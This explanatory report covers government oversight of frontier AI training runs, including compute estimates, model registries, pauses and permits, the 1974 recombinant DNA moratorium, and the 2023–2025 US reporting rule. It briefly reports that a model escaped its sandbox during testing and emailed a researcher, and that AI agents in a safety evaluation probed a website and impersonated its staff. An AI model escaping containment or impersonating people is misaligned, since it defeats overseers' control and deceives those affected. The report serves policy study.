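# Overseeing large AI training runs: registration, whistleblowing, pauses and permits

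## What a large training run is and four ways to oversee one

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially improves one. The largest runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, in data centres that a private company owns or rents, and people outside the company usually first learn of the model when it is released. Oversight of training runs means the ways a government could find out about a run earlier and, if necessary, halt it. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed registers of models, duties to report incidents, legal protection for employees who raise concerns, pauses and permits, and some of these are already law. These measures apply mainly to frontier developers, the few companies that train models at or near the largest scale.

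### Pre-training and reinforcement learning

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. In the first stage of a run, pre-training, engineers feed the model text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have it predict each next token. Software compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The largest models train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot*. The result is a base model, which continues text well but makes a poor assistant. The average prediction error that remains is called the pre-training loss.

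Reinforcement learning comes after pre-training. The model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Models now do much of this with tools, running code and working for long stretches in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the outside. Because the model takes actions during reinforcement learning, rather than only predicting text as it does in pre-training, it can do damage before the run is over.

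Jared Kaplan, chief scientist of the developer Anthropic, gave figures for the effect of this second stage in December 2026. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, he compared several models' pre-training loss with their scores on an in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one figure. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss (about 0.904 for GPT-4o and o1, 0.902 for o3) but score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. Kaplan was arguing against an OpenAI proposal to use pre-training loss as a common speed limit, so he had reason to pick striking cases, and part of the gain comes from o1 and o3 computing for longer before they answer. Even so, 22 points is a large gap between models with nearly equal loss, and an official record of only the start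 of pre-training would not have shown most of it.

Older advice on what to count is out of date for the same reason. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommended measuring only pre-training, because later tuning usually added about 1 percent to the computation and, apart from one small robotics model, at most about 14 percent in the cases they knew of. A year later, OpenAI gave priority to the later stages when it built GPT-5. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks training computation, gives this as one reason GPT-5 took less of it than GPT-4.5. A recital in the European Union's AI Act instead counts everything done to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data.

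### Measuring a run

The computation used in a training run is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in a format that allows fractions. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* gives 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP for OpenAI's early model GPT-2 and 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, almost ten thousand times as much. These figures are totals for the whole run, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

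A rule of thumb gives the total from two numbers that the developer chooses in advance:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Passing the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the corrections takes about four more. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a paper on the emissions of AI training, gives a range of 5 to 8 for the factor and uses 6. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

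Training a model with one trillion parameters (10^12) on 16.7 trillion tokens (1.67 × 10^13) takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13, or about 10^26 FLOP.

The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak in the number format common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, so we assume they average 40 percent of their peak, a fraction called utilisation. At that rate, 100,000 H100s deliver 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second and take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to perform 10^26 FLOP.

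With 10,000 chips the same run would last 290 days, which few developers would want. Chips and methods improve so quickly that, beyond a certain length of run, a developer would do better to start later with improved ones. Epoch AI puts the limit at around nine months and expects the longest runs to reach it in about 2027. A frontier run therefore needs many chips at once, and it lasts long enough for an authority to act before it ends.

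The calculation also works in reverse. Under a method that the EU accepts, a developer estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on a family of comparatively small models, applies this method to each stage of training. One trial used 8 chips for 900 seconds, each with a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second and 30 percent utilisation, for a total of 4.86 × 10^18 FLOP. For the larger model in the family, using the utilisation measured at each stage gave a total 2.2 times as high as assuming 30 percent throughout. The difference hardly matters for a model that used less than a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but a factor of two would decide whether the law applies to a model close to a threshold.

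Regulators came to favor this measure because it is available early. Heim and Koessler note that a developer can estimate the compute before training begins, and that the company renting out the chips can confirm how much was used without learning how the model works.

### Who can afford one

Building a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and running it takes about 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability. Renting the chips for a single run costs far less. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) assumes $2.50 to $3.50 per chip per hour, and at those prices the 29-day example would cost about $175 million to $245 million. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI reportedly trained on 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days, Infobae estimates $500 million to $1 billion.

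A developer's costs include experiments and serving customers as well as the final run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI tracks five developers that operate on this scale: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok.

Epoch AI estimates that these five probably used less than half of all AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest is spread over many owners and sites, and a single site may not provide much. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, for example, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest one, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Further training of an existing model is within almost anyone's reach. For the larger *Thomson* model it took about 88,000 chip-hours, which would cost a few hundred thousand dollars at Infobae's prices.

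### How large the runs are now

Developers seldom publish how much compute they use for training. Where it can, Epoch AI estimates the figure from the model's size and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and the length of the run. Otherwise it uses the model's test scores. When it tried using test scores on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The last column of the table converts each figure into days on the example cluster of 100,000 H100 chips.

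| Model | Estimated FLOP | Epoch AI's confidence | Days on the example cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | low precision | 6 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | high precision | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | speculative | 43 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | high precision | 133 |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | no grade given | 145 |

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run. Larger runs may exist, since there appears to be no published estimate of similar standing for any single closed model of 2026, meaning one whose developer does not release its parameters. Epoch AI also estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown by a factor of roughly five each year since 2020.

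Only one company has disclosed a ceiling. Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them far less. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply there notes that "most" still allows the biggest models to have exceeded 10^26 FLOP. For GPT-6 Astra, the compute can be guessed from the reported number of chips and days. At 40 percent utilisation, the total is 3 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP if the chips were as fast as an H100, and 7 to 9 × 10^26 if they had the speed that *Thomson* gives for the newer B200. These estimates rest on a press report, and nobody outside OpenAI can check them. Whether thresholds set in FLOP still catch the models that matter is a separate dispute.

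### Four instruments

An authority that wants to know who is training what needs registration, which is a duty to enter a developer, model or run in an official record. Developers don't have to wait for approval. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) cites existing American registers of food plants, medical devices and products containing nuclear material, and proposes a national one for frontier models. Developers would enter a model's size, training compute, data, security measures and test results, and would confirm or correct the entry twice a year. Those who failed to comply could be fined, and businesses could use only registered models. The proposal expressly leaves out licensing. Notification is a narrower duty to tell an authority that a run or model has crossed, or will cross, a threshold. Developers can do this before training starts by using the compute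 formula to estimate how much compute a run will take.

An authority needs incident reports to learn what went wrong, because a register does not show this. These reports notify it that a model caused or nearly caused serious harm, or escaped its limits. The US Food and Drug Administration collects similar reports on medicines and medical devices from health professionals and consumers as well as from manufacturers, as McKernon and colleagues describe. With AI, the developer is often the only witness, because outsiders have nothing to report when a model misbehaves inside its developer's own network. An outsider can report an incident if it was the target, as Epoch AI did in November 2026 when it published an account of AI agents that had probed its website and impersonated its staff during another organisation's safety evaluation.

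Both duties depend on what the company chooses to write down, so whistleblowing is the way to learn what it leaves out. Engineers know when a run began, how large it is and what happened during it. A whistleblower is an insider who reports such knowledge to a superior, an authority or the public. Few will do this if they would lose their job, so the law can make the report a protected disclosure, for which the employer may not punish them. The authority still has to investigate, because an insider may see only part of the matter or misread it.

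The remaining instruments determine whether a run may proceed. A permit is an approval that the developer must obtain before starting. To get one, the developer may have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that this particular activity is safe enough. A moratorium halts a whole class of work for a time, and it is staged if the authority lifts it step by step as conditions are met. A stop order suspends a run, release or internal use that was otherwise allowed. If the authority is unsure whether a run is safe, the developer must wait under a permit system, but under a stop-order system the run can continue until the authority has grounds to stop it.

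### Where an authority could step in

The earliest chance to oversee a run comes months before it starts, when the developer secures chips and power and decides the model's size. Outsiders can already see some of this preparation, as Epoch AI does by tracking data centre construction through satellite images and building permits. But a finished data centre looks the same whether it is training a model or serving customers.

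A permit or a moratorium would most naturally apply at the start of a training run, but outsiders have almost no way to see when a run starts. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training begins. The critic grants that something probably moved, because Anthropic's stock market prospectus also described a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

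During the run, developers save copies of the parameters at intervals and can test them. An authority could require these tests at fixed points, such as before reinforcement learning begins. It could also receive incident reports or order the run to stop. Halting a run is expensive because, at Infobae's prices, 100,000 idle chips cost $6 million to $8.4 million a day. Companies have nevertheless suspended their own runs several times in 2026.

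Internal use comes next, when the company's staff start using the new model, often to build its successor. Anthropic has said that it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model this way, and it wants Congress to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days. The last point is release, and McKernon and colleagues would require registration before public deployment.

Much can happen before a model is publicly released. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* recounts, from the company's own documentation, that Anthropic's Mythos got out of its sandbox during testing and that a researcher found out from an unexpected email sent by the model. Anthropic at first withheld the model from the public and gave access to roughly 50 partner organisations. A duty tied to public release would not have applied at the time of the escape, and it would never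 apply to a model that a company keeps to itself. Theft is also an early risk, because saved parameters can be copied long before there is a product. Anthropic said it delayed the release partly to improve protection against theft.

Internal use can also speed up the next run. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the nonprofit METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. METR saw internal data, including test scores of unreleased models, at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic redacted much of the published version and did not have to tell any authority about any of it.

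Still, there is a good argument for waiting until a model is finished, because it can then be tested, while little is known about a planned model beyond its budget and the number of FLOP. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for what a model can do and a cruder one for its risk. They would use compute early on to identify the runs that deserve scrutiny, and would generally choose safeguards based on later tests of the model itself.

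## The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974 and its staged lifting

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put the result, called recombinant DNA, into a bacterium, which copies it as it multiplies. In July 1974, leading researchers asked their colleagues to stop some of these experiments, although nobody yet knew whether they were dangerous. The pause lasted about seven months, and most of the work then resumed in stages, under rules that matched each class of experiment to a level of protection.

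### The letter of July 1974

Scientists at a 1973 conference first raised concerns about the hazards of recombinant DNA and asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider them. The academy's committee, chaired by the biochemist Paul Berg, replied with an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). Berg and ten co-signers asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One gave bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already carry. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Laboratories grew recombinant DNA in *E. coli*. Some strains of this bacterium live in the human gut and exchange genes with other species, so a harmful gene might spread. The signers asked scientists only to think carefully before experimenting with ordinary animal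 DNA.

"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules", the 1974 letter that called for the moratorium, conceded that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated, and that the pause would delay or end some worthwhile work. It asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. It also called for an international meeting early the next year.

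Only peer pressure enforced the pause. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, it was "universally observed". That can be true only of open laboratories, since the Soviet Union took up gene splicing in a secret weapons programme during the same decade. Some of the scientists who called for the pause also had commercial interests. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* recounts that Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who both signed the call, applied for a patent on the technique in 1974.

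### Asilomar

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 scientists came, along with lawyers and journalists. Some of the scientists worked for companies such as Merck and General Electric, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. The scientists had to decide whether the pause should end and, if so, how to work safely.

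Participants at the Asilomar conference agreed that most of the work should go ahead, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of risk. For minimal-risk work, researchers only had to wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench. Low-risk work also required restricted access and a ban on sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth. For moderate-risk work, the laboratory had to keep its air pressure below that of the surrounding rooms, so that air flowed inward, and use bacteria that grew poorly outside the laboratory. High-risk work required air locks, showers on leaving, and treatment of exhaust air and waste.

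The participants continued to defer a few experiments that they thought no existing facility could contain. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. They planned for precautions to be strictest at first and to change as knowledge improved.

Much of their confidence depended on bacteria that did not yet exist, ones so weakened by genetic changes that they would die outside the laboratory. Berg and colleagues expected the first of these soon and reported an agreement to make them freely available to all researchers.

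### The Guidelines of 1976

The Asilomar statement was not binding. NIH spent sixteen months turning it into detailed rules, debated three versions in public meetings, and issued its Guidelines on 23 June 1976. NIH (1976) noted in its announcement that the Guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes six kinds of experiment that remained prohibited. These included the experiments deferred at Asilomar, as well as releasing recombinant organisms into the environment, making plant diseases worse, and spreading drug resistance where it could undermine treatment. British rules of the same year prohibited no experiment outright.

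Every permitted experiment received two ratings. The physical level set the standard for the laboratory, from ordinary good practice (P1) to an isolated maximum-containment facility (P4). For work in *E. coli*, a biological level from EK1 to EK3 set how weak the bacteria and the DNA carrying the new genes had to be. EK1 meant a standard laboratory strain, which does not normally settle in the gut. EK2 meant a system in which the added genes had less than about one chance in 100 million of surviving outside the laboratory. EK3 required tests in animals or people to confirm this. The table gives some ratings for "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher inserted a mixture of fragments from an organism's whole DNA without knowing what each contained.

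| Source of the DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that naturally exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |
| Plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
| Birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Primates | P3 or P4 | EK3 with P3, EK2 with P4 |

The ratings were higher for DNA from species more closely related to humans, because primate DNA was more likely to contain a hidden virus or a gene that would act in the human body. Researchers could lower the ratings with evidence. For example, a researcher who purified a fragment of bird DNA to 99 percent and showed that it held no harmful genes could drop either the physical or the biological level by one step. A thoroughly studied, harmless fragment taken from a shotgun experiment needed only P1 or P2 with EK1.

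Some experiments were permitted only with safety technology that was scarce or not yet available. By January 1977 NIH had certified only a few EK2 systems and no EK3 systems. Singer noted that work with primate DNA was therefore possible only in the handful of P4 laboratories. Experiments with mammal DNA, which the 1974 letter had only asked researchers to treat with care, now required a certified weakened host.

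### Enforcement through grants

NIH enforced the Guidelines, which were not law, through its grants. A researcher applying for money had to estimate the hazards of the project, name the containment level and certify that suitable facilities existed. A biohazard committee at the university inspected the equipment. NIH's scientific reviewers then checked the researcher's judgment when assessing the proposal, and could refer disagreements to NIH's advisory committee. For grantees, the application therefore served as both registration and permit, because NIH had a record of the project before it began and could refuse to pay for it.

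NIH later handed most of this work to the local committees. Under the Guidelines still in force in 2026, researchers register projects with their institution's committee. Some experiments need its approval before they start, others need only notice when they start, and many are exempt. Institutions must register the committees with NIH and report significant accidents within 30 days, or immediately for some exposures (NIH, 2026). NIH has drafted a replacement policy, open for comment until October 2026, that would extend the rules to all biohazards but would also apply only to institutions that NIH supports.

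The original Guidelines applied only to NIH-funded research, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Other federal agencies soon agreed to impose them on their own grantees. The Guidelines did not bind private companies, but Singer wrote that NIH expected most to comply voluntarily. Members of Congress proposed extending the rules to industry, but none of the proposals became law. Many companies nevertheless submitted their projects to NIH for approval.

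Some local governments acted on their own. In 1976, amid a dispute over Harvard's plan for a recombinant DNA laboratory, Cambridge, Massachusetts, appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer. After months of hearings, the board approved the research with safeguards similar to those of Asilomar (Observer, *When the Future Came to City Hall*, 2026). Observer credits these clear rules with attracting the biotechnology industry that later grew in the city, although the presence of Harvard and MIT must also have helped.

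NIH made a major revision to the Guidelines in December 1978, then revised them about every three months for some years, mostly to relax them. It also funded experiments to measure the risks. Looking back in 2008, Berg found no reported case in which recombinant DNA had endangered public health. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on AI policy, cites this record as evidence that careful controls need not sacrifice progress. But the record also fits the view that the feared hazards were small from the start. If so, the case shows that researchers can resume work in an orderly way under strict rules, but not that such rules would contain a serious danger.

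### The gain-of-function pause

Forty years after Berg's letter, the US government used its funding to pause some gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new properties. The disputed experiments make pathogens more harmful or more contagious. In October 2014 the White House halted new federal funding for experiments expected to do this to the viruses that cause influenza, SARS or MERS, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, adopted case-by-case review. A panel weighed the risks and benefits of any project likely to create a more dangerous potential pandemic pathogen before the department funded it.

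In 1976, a biologist could look up the required containment in a table before designing an experiment. When a pause ended with case-by-case review instead, reviewers could consider details that no table would cover. But researchers could no longer plan around a known rule, because they could not be sure how the panel would decide.

The dispute reopened in 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered funding agencies to suspend or review possibly dangerous gain-of-function projects. By September 2026, 40 projects were still on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). A government-wide policy of July 2026 goes further than the earlier pause by prohibiting federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research on any biological agent, not only those on a list, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research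 And Restricts Certain International Projects*. Borderline projects go to an independent review body, and institutions or researchers that violate the policy can lose eligibility for funding for up to five years.

A magazine report republished on Huxiu quotes critics of the policy. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, said it could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, said it would have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Their complaints show how hard it is to base a rule on what an experiment might produce rather than on the materials that go into it.

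The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) found that federal policy generally did not cover privately funded research, except for work with certain listed agents and toxins. That gap largely remains. The law firm Jones Day (2026) reports that the 2026 policy itself states that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research will take further legislation.

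### The argument from biology to AI

Advocates of an AI slowdown cite Asilomar because competitors managed to stop together. AI developers face a collective action problem because each might prefer a slower race, but none wants to slow down alone. *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (Fountain, 2026), written for NPR's Planet Money, presents the biologists' pause as a solution to a similar problem. Both technologies were also young and developing quickly when concerns arose.

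The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, has already tried to repeat the exercise for AI. It held a conference at Asilomar in 2017 that produced a set of principles for AI. In 2023 it called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but the leading developers did not pause. The biologists, by contrast, had agreed to delay specific experiments until a meeting that was already planned, and the people who asked for the delay were doing the research themselves.

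Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* contrasts AI with a newer moratorium in biology. In December 2024, scientists called on their own field never to create mirror life, microbes built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, because immune defences might fail against them. The moratorium was still holding in May 2026. Mint attributes this to five conditions: the field agreed that the harm could not be contained, no commercial money had been invested, the community was small, no state had staked its position on winning, and the pioneers were willing to give up their own work.

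The events of 1974 suggest that a pause can hold without all five. The signers disagreed with other scientists about the danger, and two of them were seeking a patent. But the Asilomar statement recorded that the technique had no practical application yet, so nobody lost a product or a customer by stopping. The size of the community is a weaker objection to the comparison with AI, since there are only a few frontier developers. They may find it harder to agree than a larger number of academics did, because each has far more money at stake.

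Public funding matters more, because NIH could enforce its rules by withholding grants, whereas frontier AI developers pay for training with revenue and investors' money. A government that wanted the same control over them would need a law requiring permits, and fifty years of biosafety policy have not produced a general law of that kind for private laboratories.

Historians of science question how much can be concluded from the example. Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University who helped organise the fiftieth-anniversary meeting, said that Asilomar had become a "mythical sort of event" that people invoke in many different ways (Michigan Public, 2025). Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, who study the relations between science and government, object that regulators are always catching up when experts are left to define the problem. Observer offers the Cambridge hearings as an answer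 to a similar concern, since residents questioned the experts and made the recommendations themselves.

Sorting experiments by hazard may be the hardest feature to copy for AI training runs. A biologist's plan specified where the DNA came from, which host would carry it and how much culture the laboratory would grow, so a committee could assign a containment level before work began. The compute and data planned for a training run are a much weaker guide to the finished model. Biologists were also uncertain, and Singer called the hazard estimates of 1976 "conjectural and speculative". But they could start with strict containment and relax it as evidence accumulated, partly because evidence from one experiment applied to the next. Many laboratories could use the same certified strain of weakened bacteria, for example. A new AI model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, so the same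 sandbox may not contain it.

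## The American reporting rule for training runs, 2023 to 2025

The National Institutes of Health knew about recombinant DNA projects in advance because researchers needed its money. The US government needed a legal power to make companies report when they trained AI models with their own funds. In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act to require these reports. The Commerce Department then ran a mandatory survey and drafted a permanent rule, but President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the rule was final. Trump's arrangements with frontier developers since then have been voluntary.

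### Proposals for a national registry

A few months before Biden's order, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that countries register their largest generative models. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and technology, had advised OpenAI since 2018. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was a former California Supreme Court justice, and Tim O'Reilly ran a technology publishing company. They pointed out that governments knew only what developers chose to disclose, and that even developers could only guess what their rivals were building.

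Under Hadfield and colleagues' plan, developers would register any model at least slightly more capable than GPT-4. They would confidentially disclose its size, training methods, training data and known abilities, but would not hand over the model or the data. In the United States, a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the registry. It would be illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model, so customers would ask for proof of registration. Developers who misled the registry would face substantial penalties, at the least removal from it. Because nobody could lawfully use a model after its removal, the office would have some of the power of a licensing authority, although Hadfield and colleagues presented the registry as a light measure with no other requirements.

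Hadfield developed the idea further in *AI Model Registries* (2024), with Elliot McKernon, Gwyn Glasser and Deric Cheng. McKernon and colleagues replaced the comparison with GPT-4 with numbers, chosen so that no model released before 2024 would qualify. In their example, a developer would register a model that met any of these conditions:

- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute
- at least 10^14 training tokens
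- at least 10^12 parameters in use for each token
- at least 10^23 FLOP, if the training data mainly concerned a high-risk field or the model had shown that it made dangerous work in one easier. The fields include nuclear technology, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication.

The extra conditions cover some models below the 10^26 FLOP threshold. For example, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10^14 tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^14, or 6 × 10^25 FLOP, but the developer would still have to register the model because of the amount of data. To limit paperwork, developers could group similar versions into a family. They would file a complete new entry only when a version exceeded the family's most capable member by, for example, 20 percent in size, compute or data.

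Other industries often require registration earlier. In the United States, companies must register a new drug before clinical trials and a pesticide before manufacture, and regulators review nuclear facilities from the design phase. McKernon and colleagues accepted that an AI model could do harm before release, for example by escaping during a test. They still set the deadline at public release, because developers can't report final test results for an unfinished model and never release many of the models they train. They left oversight during development as a long-term aim. A government with this registry might learn of a training run only after it had ended.

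Only approved officials would see the full entries, since saboteurs could use the location of a data centre and criminals could learn from the results of dangerous-capability tests. The public could look up whether a model was registered, much as Americans can look up approved drugs. The European Union's chemicals register similarly publishes how to classify and label a substance but keeps its full composition secret. Fines would be a percentage of the developer's annual turnover, as in EU data protection law, where the maximum is 4 percent. Business customers who used unregistered models could also be liable.

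Some of the registers that McKernon and colleagues cite are stricter than their proposed AI registry, which would rely mainly on what developers reported about themselves. The Federal Select Agent Program, which covers American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and toxins, uses inspections to check what laboratories report and runs background checks on key staff.

### Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110

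An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and it can bind companies only through powers that Congress has granted. Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony to ensure that American industry can supply the national defence.

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110*, as the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) prints it, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties. One fell on companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. These are general-purpose models that could perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, such as designing weapons. The companies had to report:

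- current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model's parameters, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers to find flaws, including tests for help with biological weapons and for self-replication.

The rule also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power.

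The order set provisional thresholds until the department chose its own. The threshold for models was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA, because a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. For clusters of machines in a single data centre with fast connections between them, the threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

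The example cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, which can complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days, is right at this threshold. The cluster reports would therefore have shown officials where a developer could complete a reportable run within about a month, even if no developer had reported one.

The order also covered foreign developers who rented American chips. It told the department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. These reports would have given officials a source of information besides the developer. For these rules, Biden relied on the president's emergency economic powers instead of the Defense Production Act.

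### The proposed rule of September 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that also handles export controls, drafted a rule to make the reports routine. It published the draft in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September and gave the public a month to comment.

A company or individual had to notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations, or of a cluster above 10^20 operations per second. Integer operations counted as well as floating-point ones, so a developer could not avoid reporting by changing the number format. A multiplication followed by an addition counted as two operations, as in the usual formula for training compute. The draft no longer required all the machines in a cluster to be in one data centre, but it raised the minimum connection speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. BIS planned a separate survey for biological models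 above 10^23 operations.

The size of the run alone triggered a notification, so a developer could not avoid one by arguing that its model would be harmless. The draft defined training to include both pre-training and reinforcement learning, but it did not specify whether developers had to add the stages together. If pre-training took 7 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning 5 × 10^25, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 would have been reportable, but a developer might have claimed that these were two runs, each below the threshold.

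Notifications were due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Each had to include the developer's plans for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions on the subjects listed in the order, and could ask about any other matter of safety, reliability or national security. The developer had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and 7 days to clarify one. A developer with nothing further to report had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop notifying BIS.

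This schedule would have given officials several months' notice of most large runs, because developers need time to secure the chips. But a run decided on quickly could finish before officials were notified. Suppose a developer that already had 100,000 H100s decided in late April to start a run of 10^26 operations on 1 May. The run would end around 30 May, the notification would be due on 15 July, and the answers to BIS's questions could arrive in the middle of August or later. The developer would not have had to wait for BIS in any case, because the draft gave it no power to delay or stop a run.

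### Objections and replies

The legal objection was that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to secure supplies for defence, whereas frontier models are mostly commercial products. BIS replied in the draft rule that the Act expressly allows studies of whether industry can support the national defence. It added that manufacturers already used AI in military aircraft, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, and that the government needed to know whether a model was reliable and secure before relying on it. This is a good answer for models that the armed forces might buy. For other models, BIS had to rely on the broader argument that the government must prepare for adversaries who use American models to develop weapons. Trump's revocation of the order left the legal question unresolved.

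Complaints about the workload were easier to answer. BIS estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, and it expected no more than 15 companies to qualify, all of them well-resourced. If 15 reported, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or some eight weeks of one employee's time, a small expense compared with the cost of a frontier run. McKernon and colleagues still thought quarterly reports were too frequent. They warned that these would put constant administrative pressure on developers, and they expected two updates a year to capture the same safety information. They also worried that smaller companies could cross a fixed threshold as computing became cheaper. BIS intended to update the thresholds over time, which would limit the number of companies affected.

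Keeping the information secret was a harder problem, because one set of files would describe how each leading developer protected its models. BIS called the information extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to collect and store it, although the draft told companies to send their notifications by email. The Defense Production Act forbids officials from publishing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence.

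Hadfield and colleagues had argued that it was not democratically legitimate for companies alone to know about such powerful systems. Yet because of the same confidentiality, only companies and officials would have known about these systems under both their registry and the draft rule. They defended keeping the information from the public as a way to protect trade secrets and encourage innovation, and left open whether later policies should make more of it public.

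Some opponents of a register fear it will grow into a licensing system. McKernon and colleagues deny that their proposed register is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. They argue that knowledge about AI safety is too immature for compulsory standards, and that officials with good information can intervene lightly before a problem calls for heavier rules. But they also list licensing, mandatory off switches and pauses in development among the measures a register could make possible. Hadfield and colleagues likewise call registration an important first step for policymakers who want licences. The fear is therefore reasonable as a forecast, though the BIS draft gave officials no authority to refuse a run, and a permit system would have needed a separate legal basis.

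A developer with bad intentions could also choose not to report. Hadfield and colleagues thought registration would still have some value, because once responsible companies had registered, the authorities could concentrate on those that had not. That works only if officials can find the unregistered developers by other means, such as the reports on computing clusters and foreign cloud customers that Biden's order called for.

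### The reports filed before the revocation

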